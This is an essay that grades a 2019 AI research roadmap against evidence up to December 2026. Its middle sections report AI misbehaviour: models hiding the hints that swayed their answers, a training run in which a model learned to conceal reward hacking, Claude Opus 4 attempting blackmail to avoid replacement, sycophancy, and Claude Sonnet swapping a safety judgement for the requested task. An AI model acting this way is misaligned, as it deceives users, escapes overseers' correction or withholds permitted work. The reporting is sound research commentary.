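There are early signs of progress towards the 2039 milestone of causal discoveries fit for a journal. Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes and ranks hypotheses, was asked how certain packets of bacterial DNA spread between species. Its top answer was that they borrow tails from different viruses. Penadés, Gottweis and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science* that researchers at Imperial College London had already reached the same answer through years of experiments that they had not yet published. The system had a lot of help, since the researchers had framed the question and their earlier papers contained useful clues.

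Kosmos is an AI system that analyses data and reads papers for hours at a time. In *Kosmos: An AI Scientist for Autonomous Discovery* (2025), Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues asked scientists to check statements from its reports. The scientists found about 79 percent of all the statements accurate, but only 58 percent of those that interpreted several results together, as causal explanations usually do.

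AI's success in mathematics does not count towards this milestone. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is a far greater intellectual achievement than most journal articles, but it follows from axioms, and a computer can check every step without an experiment. To show that a gene causes a disease, researchers have to change the gene, or find an equivalent natural experiment, and wait for the result.

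### The eviction adviser

In the Roadmap's thirteenth vignette, an AI assistant combines conversation with expert knowledge. Susan comes home to a notice that gives her 24 hours to leave her flat. She asks the assistant to find short-term housing, and it asks whether something is wrong, because her lease has eight months to run. It finds the tenancy law for her city, explains the difficult passages and offers to put her in touch with legal aid in the morning. It also introduces her to people who have faced eviction, including other tenants of the same landlord.

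Today's assistants can handle most of that conversation, and some tenants already rely on them. NBC News reported in October 2025 that Lynn White, a tenant in Long Beach, California, had overturned her eviction on appeal with help from ChatGPT and another AI tool. But one success is not enough to judge how often such advice is right.

Gil and Selman wanted the advice to be based on the original laws and to show the connection clearly. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested commercial products that work this way, searching a legal database before they answer. The products still gave false or unsupported information in 17 to 33 percent of cases. Susan, unlike a lawyer, probably couldn't catch such errors. In 2024, New York City's official chatbot for businesses made a mistake directly relevant to her case when it told a reporter for The Markup that a landlord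 could lawfully lock out a tenant. This is generally illegal in the city after 30 days' residence. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but a tenant could still lose her home because of one.

The vignette also leaves out whether a court has ordered the eviction, which a housing lawyer would ask first. In most of the United States, a landlord cannot remove a tenant without a court order. If Susan's landlord wrote the notice himself, she can probably stay. If a sheriff posted it after a judgment, as happens in Florida with 24 hours' warning, she needs an emergency motion that night, and legal aid in the morning may come too late. No widely used assistant offers the introductions to other tenants, which would require a landlord's tenants to share private histories with a common service.

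### Prediction in place of assembly

LLMs acquired their language ability without the Roadmap's modules and knowledge bases. Developers train a network to predict each word, or fragment of a word, in a text from the ones before it. After each guess, the training program slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the correct word more likely. A network that has picked up the fact that a duck is a bird makes better guesses about sentences on ducks, so it can learn such facts without anyone entering them. Over trillions of words, the network learns grammar, facts, translation and a fair amount of reasoning. Companies then turn this text predictor into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies.

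The main ingredients, including the transformer, already existed in 2019. A month before the first workshop, Google published BERT, a transformer that learned by filling in missing words and could then be adapted to many language tasks. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could attempt summaries and translations without being trained specifically for either. The Roadmap doesn't mention the transformer, BERT or GPT-2. Its account of language processing relies on "recurrent neural network methods", which process words one at a time and are slow to train on very large amounts of text. It briefly mentions attention, the transformer's central mechanism, with traffic forecasting as the main example.

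The third workshop came close to the idea. Its chapter, also published separately by CRA as *Workshop III A Research Roadmap for Self Aware Learning* (2019), notes that engineers can adapt a network trained on everyday photographs to read medical images by retraining only its last layer or two. Lists of numbers that represent words could be reused similarly. But the participants found it "unclear how to move from these two cases to general approaches", although BERT was already such an approach for language. BERT was only three months old when they met, however, and very few people in 2019 expected text prediction to achieve as much as it has.

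LLMs have also changed the role of knowledge bases, making them less necessary but much easier to build. In *AutoSchemaKG*, Bai, Fan and colleagues (2025) used an LLM to turn 50 million documents into a network of 5.9 billion links, with no manual work. That is several times the Roadmap's estimate of a billion facts for everyday knowledge, though nobody has checked more than a tiny part of the network.

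Defenders of the original plan can point to the search tools and other programs that companies now connect to LLMs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis depends on Lean, a symbolic program that checks every step, and a neural network paired with a symbolic checker is the kind of hybrid the Roadmap aimed for. Choosing ready-made tools for a model is also close to the Roadmap's first milestone for integrated intelligence.

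This counts in the Roadmap's favour, but it concerns the tools around the LLM rather than the LLM itself. Gil and Selman thought that combining components would need a new science, with a formal language for describing how they fit together. In practice the components mostly exchange ordinary text and code, and the LLM selects which tools to use. Only the LLM is needed to hold a conversation or explain a textbook.

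None of the 111 milestones covers writing software or proving theorems, two of the things AI now does best. The Roadmap imagines a system that suggests designs to a team of programmers, but it assumes that people will still program "at a higher level". Both omissions probably stem from its treatment of reinforcement learning, which Gil and Selman discuss mainly as a link between AI and brain science. This method has driven much of the recent progress in coding and theorem proving. Programs can test code and check proofs automatically, so a model can practise on millions of problems and learn from what works.

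### The forecast about general intelligence

Gil and Selman wrote in their introduction that even after 20 years AI would be "far from having general intelligent capabilities". They did not define the phrase, but a few paragraphs earlier they quoted a list of what makes human intelligence so versatile. The list includes reasoning, using language, proving theorems, playing difficult games, summarising information, making art and music, and writing histories. Current AI systems do everything on that list, some of it better than nearly all people. The forecast has already failed if "general" means breadth, but the evidence is mixed if it means doing any intellectual job as dependably as a capable person.

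The most cited measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon at up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. The tests are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, and most jobs require a higher success rate.

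METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did much worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on its own work in a similar trial, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, stopped at first attempts and chose their own output over better human work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but on this work Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable averaged 17 points higher. Benchmark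 scores can therefore fail to show which of two models is better at a job.

Forecasters weigh this evidence differently. In November 2026, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" arriving before 2028 at 65 percent. The term roughly means an AI that can do the thinking tasks people typically can. His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two or three years. Hassabis has proposed a severe test in which a system trained only on what was known in 1911 would have to derive general relativity.

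Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, go further and expect that at some point in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They changed their forecast largely because of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

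Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are more cautious in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, and they expect people and organisations to determine how quickly AI has effects. But they also expect AI to keep improving quickly, so even their view gives little support to the Roadmap's forecast. The AAAI survey respondents who doubted that scaling alone would produce general intelligence answered before most of the results described here.

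The forecast will hold only if AI remains weak at open-ended work until about 2040. That weakness may last, because good judgement is harder to check than a proof. But AI systems could barely hold a conversation in 2019 and now do days of skilled work, so they seem unlikely to remain "far from" general intelligence for another 13 years.

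## Trust, lasting learning and robots: the milestones against experiments and trials

Progress has been slower on the Roadmap's milestones for trust and physical work than on those for conversation. AI systems give fluent explanations for their answers, but often leave out what determined them. Robots can fold laundry and make coffee, but seldom reliably in an unfamiliar house. The table grades 17 milestones, 11 of which were due in 2024.

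| Milestone | Due | Grade when due | December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanations of recommendations and of a system's own actions | 2024 | Partly met | Partly met | Fluent explanations that often omit what drove the answer |
| Accurate, readable models for data with meaningful features | 2024 | Met | Met | Explainable boosting machines |
| Interpretable or explainable models required in all high-risk uses | 2029 | Not due | Partly met | European law grants explanations of some decisions |
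| Theory of error, and uncertainty measures for simple data shift | 2024 | Met | Met | Conformal prediction |
| Conveying uncertainty so that users can step in | 2029 | Not due | Partly met | Some models admit ignorance more often, but stated confidence is unreliable |
| Users can correct undesirable behaviour | 2024 | Partly met | Partly met | Models accept corrections, including wrong ones |
| Ethics and context considered in pursuing goals | 2024 | Partly met | Partly met | Some models reasoned about ethics and acted against it |
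| Persuasive arguments from shared experiences and goals | 2024 | Partly met | Partly met | Experiments disagree on how much tailoring helps |
| Ethical rules followed when persuading users | 2024 | Partly met | Partly met | Greater persuasiveness came with more false claims |
| Warnings when others manipulate the user | 2029 | Not due | Partly met | Some phones warn of scam calls |
| Data shift corrected in one field, and better few-example learning | 2024 | Met | Met | A breast-screening test; learning from prompts |
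| Two or more kinds of durability in one system | 2029 | Not due | Met | LLMs combine transfer with few-example learning |
| Data shift, memory, transfer and new tasks all handled together | 2039 | Not due | Not met | Updating a network still damages old knowledge |
| Robots learn complex activities from demonstration and simulated practice | 2024 | Partly met | Partly met | Simulation works better for walking than for handling objects |
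| Robots combine several senses in cluttered scenes | 2024 | Partly met | Met | Warehouse robots stow goods by sight and touch |
| Robots learn from non-experts, one-on-one and in groups | 2024 | Partly met | Partly met | Home demonstrations work; little evidence on groups |
| Robots handle soft objects and liquids, and work safely around people | 2029 | Not due | Partly met | Laundry and coffee, with thin evidence on safety |

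### Convincing explanations and true ones

Two workshops wrote separate milestones on explanation. The self-aware learning group wanted accurate models that people can read, for data with meaningful features such as age or blood pressure. This goal was nearly met when the group wrote it. Microsoft released a free version of the explainable boosting machine in 2019. The model scores each feature separately and adds the scores, so a doctor can see on a graph how each feature affects the prediction.

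Rich Caruana and colleagues had shown the value of such models in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Their model linked asthma to a lower risk of death among pneumonia patients, because hospitals had been sending those with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. Using this pattern to decide who could go home would have been dangerous, and doctors spotted the problem because they could read the model.

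Nobody can read an LLM that way, and its explanation of an answer is just more generated text. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) repeats Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible explanations, which convince a reader, and faithful ones, which reflect how the model reasoned. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test for faithfulness in which researchers change one detail of a question and see whether the decision changes. If it does, a faithful explanation should mention that detail.

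In the most common version of this test, researchers plant a hint, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models in *Lie to Me*, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs, and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 percent of the models' working notes but in only 28.6 percent of their final answers, so a user who reads only the answer will usually miss it. Three ways of scoring the same cases gave results up to 12.9 points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

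AI agents also pick up hints from emails and files. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models evidence of a user's preferences before asking for a view on an issue such as a county vote about resettling Afghan refugees. The identically worded evidence appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a file search. When an answer matched the preference, every model was less likely to disclose that it had tailored the answer if the evidence came from the search. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it.

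Training can make the problem worse. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a run in which the training process put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google looked for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts to a high score. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent during training, while words associated with them fell by 61 percent. The model did not mention 11.2 percent of its shortcuts at the start and 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before. The run was small and did not feed into any product, but it shows that rewarding acceptable explanations is risky, because the model may learn to change the explanation and keep the behaviour.

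*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to get the answer. A model can answer an easy question without its written steps, but it probably cannot do a long calculation without them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning to see whether they affect what follows, and it links the influence of the written steps to the difficulty of the task. This is reassuring about complicated plans, which would be hard for a model to work out without written steps. It is less reassuring for someone asking for advice. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), final answers were less faithful to the reasoning when the model was less certain (correlations between 0.33 and 0.80), which is when users most need dependable explanations.

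In medicine, for example, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested the faithfulness of clinical AI systems, that is, whether the reasons they cited drove their answers. Only 19.2 percent of the cited symptoms did, and 31.8 percent of the cited anatomy. These figures probably exaggerate the problem. If a patient has four symptoms of appendicitis, a good doctor would make the same diagnosis without one of them, yet all four are honest reasons for it. Even so, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers test medical AI.

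The law has begun to require explanations. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian customer, denied a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check, had a right to an intelligible account of the procedure actually applied, and that a complex formula was not enough. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems. Its rules for those systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them to as late as December 2027. American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, but no general federal law covers other high-risk uses. The EU court's ruling in effect requires a faithful explanation, which an LLM's own account of its decision cannot yet guarantee.

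### Confidence and accuracy

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose it answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it is 90 percent confident but gets only 45 right, or 75 percent. On the other 40 it is 60 percent confident and gets 24 right, or 60 percent. The gap is 15 points in the first group and zero in the second, so the average gap, weighted by the number of questions, is 9 points.

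OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy on a set of exam questions. The gap was under one percentage point for the raw text predictor and about seven after OpenAI trained it to be a helpful assistant, so this training made the model's confidence less informative.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame false statements in large part on how developers test models. Most tests give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so models score better by guessing. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models on a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. A small version of GPT-5 declined to answer 52 percent of the questions and got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong. o4-mini did slightly better on the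 usual measure, the share of correct answers, but made nearly three times as many errors.

Newer models have not improved on every measure. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) tested nine OpenAI models, released between May 2024 and July 2026, on problems whose ideal probabilities can be calculated exactly. The newer models' probabilities were no closer to the ideal than those of the older models. The newer models were run with extended reasoning switched off, so the result may not hold for normal use. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test on rival companies' models because Anthropic has never given users access to these probabilities and Google has withdrawn access for its latest models.

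Theory is further ahead. Gil and Selman wrote that there were "essentially no existing methods" for measuring uncertainty under data shift, but Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues had published one four months earlier in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Conformal prediction gives a range of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent of the time. Their method gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new population. It works only if someone can estimate how the old and new populations differ, but it is enough for the "basic cases" in the 2024 milestone.

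### Correction, flattery and persuasion

Users can usually correct a chatbot in one sentence, but a system that accepts every correction will also accept wrong ones. *SycEval* (Fanous et al., 2025) challenged three assistants' answers to maths and medical questions. The assistants switched to a correct answer in 43.5 percent of cases and to an incorrect one in 14.7 percent. Models can also miss some instructions when users give them many. When Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) asked models to include 500 specified words in a business report, the best model included about 68 percent of them.

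Users also need to know when a system is doing something other than what they asked. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classified the written reasoning of three leading models. DeepSeek-V3 reasoned faithfully about the task in 81.3 percent of cases. Claude Sonnet often made a safety judgement instead of doing the task, and its reasoning looked so responsible that a reader would need to see the original instruction to notice the change.

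The 2024 milestone on social norms requires only that systems take ethics "into consideration" when pursuing goals. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), an experiment by Anthropic and its collaborators, showed that a model can do this and still act unethically. The researchers gave models control of a fictional company's email, where each model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 percent of runs, and several models noted in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical but attempted it anyway. The researchers had deliberately left few other options, and Anthropic has since replaced Claude Opus 4.

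Flattery is a more everyday failure. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone. People who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became less willing to repair the relationship but rated its answers more highly. Companies that train on users' ratings therefore have a reason to make the problem worse. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered users too much.

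The Roadmap expected AI systems to build persuasive arguments from what they share with a user. Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler form of tailoring in debates with 900 people. When GPT-4 knew facts such as its opponent's age and politics, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 percent of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that personalisation made little difference. Filling conversations with factual claims worked better. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, which puts persuasion in conflict with the milestone on ethical guidelines.

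Some protection against manipulation by others already exists. In 2025, Google introduced a feature that listens for signs of fraud during calls on some Android phones and warns the user. Protecting users from ordinary advertising or political pressure is harder, because the system would have to infer what the user wants and detect whether someone is working against it.

### Jane's health assistant

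In the first vignette, Jane has type 1 diabetes, anxiety and a rare allergy to sesame. Her assistant reads her medical records and blood sugar, coaches her through stress, checks for drug interactions and discovers the allergy from her symptoms and diet.

The diabetes part was close to reality in 2019. Two months after the Roadmap's release, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a six-month trial, with 168 patients, of a pump that adjusts insulin automatically. Patients using the pump increased their time in the target blood sugar range from 61 to 71 percent, while the comparison group stayed at 59 percent. The pump runs a specialised control program that can't hold a conversation and has no general medical knowledge.

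There is also some evidence for the coaching. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, with 210 adults. Among users with generalised anxiety, symptoms of the condition fell by an average of 31 percent. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so the trial cannot show that Therabot is as good as a therapist. Staff also monitored the messages for safety.

General medical advice from LLMs has had worse results. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. LLMs working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same LLMs did so in less than 34.5 percent, no better than those who used their normal methods, such as a web search. Some users left out important details, and others did not pick the right one from several suggestions.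 The models date from 2024, but a stronger model would not necessarily fix these problems in how people and LLMs communicate.

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can connect to medical records and fitness apps and is the closest product yet to Jane's assistant. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested it on 60 written cases and reported in *Nature Medicine* that it underestimated the urgency of 52 percent of the emergencies. The emergencies it underestimated included diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication that people with Jane's type of diabetes are especially prone to. The cases were designed to be difficult, but an assistant that makes this mistake could not safely look after her alone.

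AI has done better as a second opinion for professionals. OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain, studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics in 2025. Clinicians whose software warned them of possible mistakes made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors. They could ignore bad advice and supply the details that patients leave out. The vignette's assistant has to work without a clinician for most of the day.

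### Learning after training

Data shift, the mismatch with training data that the Roadmap warned about, can come from different patients, a new scanner or a new disease. Wong and colleagues (2021) found a serious example at the University of Michigan's hospital, where they checked a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and was much less accurate than its maker, Epic, had reported, probably in part because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently.

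Correction is possible in narrow cases. When a clinic replaces its mammography machine, an AI program that reads the scans may begin to flag too many or too few women. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) fixed this by comparing the program's scores before and after the change and realigning them, without waiting for new diagnoses. The method assumes that the population of women being screened has not changed. It meets the 2024 milestone, which requires correction only in a focused field, but it would not have fixed the sepsis program.

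LLMs have far exceeded the Roadmap's hopes for learning from few examples. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) showed that GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to the network. In 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Aycock and colleagues later found that most of the benefit in such experiments came from the translated sentences, and little from the grammatical explanations.

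This learning disappears when the prompt does. To keep it, developers must either store it outside the network, as chatbots do with saved notes, or retrain. Retraining brings back catastrophic forgetting, an old problem described by Gil and Selman in which new training overwrites what the network had learned. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by having a model write its own notes and train on them. Its score on questions about passages no longer in its prompt rose from 33.5 to 47 percent, but it got worse at earlier passages as it trained on new ones. Companies mostly avoid the problem by releasing a new model every few months. This keeps products up to date, but it is the frequent re-engineering that the Roadmap wanted to end.

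### Robots in homes and workplaces

The first robot milestones concern learning from ordinary people and working in clutter. In *On Bringing Robots Home* (2023), Shafiullah and colleagues at New York University recorded household tasks with a cheap grabbing tool and an iPhone. In ten homes, their robot learned each new task from about five minutes of demonstration and 15 minutes of further training. It succeeded 81 percent of the time across 109 tasks, mostly short ones such as opening a drawer. The demonstrator needs no robotics expertise, but the study did not test teaching by a group, which the milestone also includes.

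Robots can now manage clutter in warehouses. Amazon's engineers reported in 2025 that a robot with cameras and force sensors had placed more than 500,000 items on densely packed fabric shelves, at about the speed of human workers. An engineered warehouse is much easier for a robot than a home, where the furniture moves and each kitchen is different.

Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, tested that harder case in April 2025 with its model π0.5. It trained the model partly on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, then had robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were new to them. They did nearly as well as robots trained in the test homes, though they still made frequent mistakes. In November 2025 the company reported that a later version, which had improved through practice, made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in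 a new home for more than two. These results with liquids and soft objects are impressive, but they cover only a few rehearsed tasks and were reported by the developer itself.

The 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, a broader test run by a Stanford group that includes Fei-Fei Li, gives a lower estimate. It set 50 long household tasks in simulation, and the winning team scored 26 percent, including partial credit for unfinished tasks.

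Gil and Selman expected robotics to be "the first field where we have good ideas about intermediate representations", meaning reusable internal descriptions between raw input and action. Instead, robotics borrowed representations from models trained on images and text. Google's RT-2 (2023) began as a model trained on pictures and text from the web. Engineers then wrote robot movements as strings of numbers, so that the model could predict a movement much as it predicts a word. On objects and settings missing from its robot training, it succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for its predecessor. π0.5 also starts from a vision and language model. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, the latest in a line of robotics models built on Gemini.

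These models learned from web data what a cup is and where people usually put one, but very little about how hard to grip it, so developers still collect many hours of robot data. Robots learn to walk largely in simulation, as the Roadmap envisioned, but simulators are worse at reproducing cloth, liquids and the feel of contact.

The evidence on safety around people is the weakest. Figure, a robot maker, reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory over 11 months. Agility's Digit had moved over 100,000 containers at a Georgia warehouse by then, but in an area separate from workers. When 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot, in October 2025, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter watched it take five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher under a person's remote control. The 2029 milestone requires a robot that is safe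 to leave with an elderly person, which neither factory shifts nor remote control can show. That would take long trials in ordinary homes, with a public count of falls, collisions and injuries.
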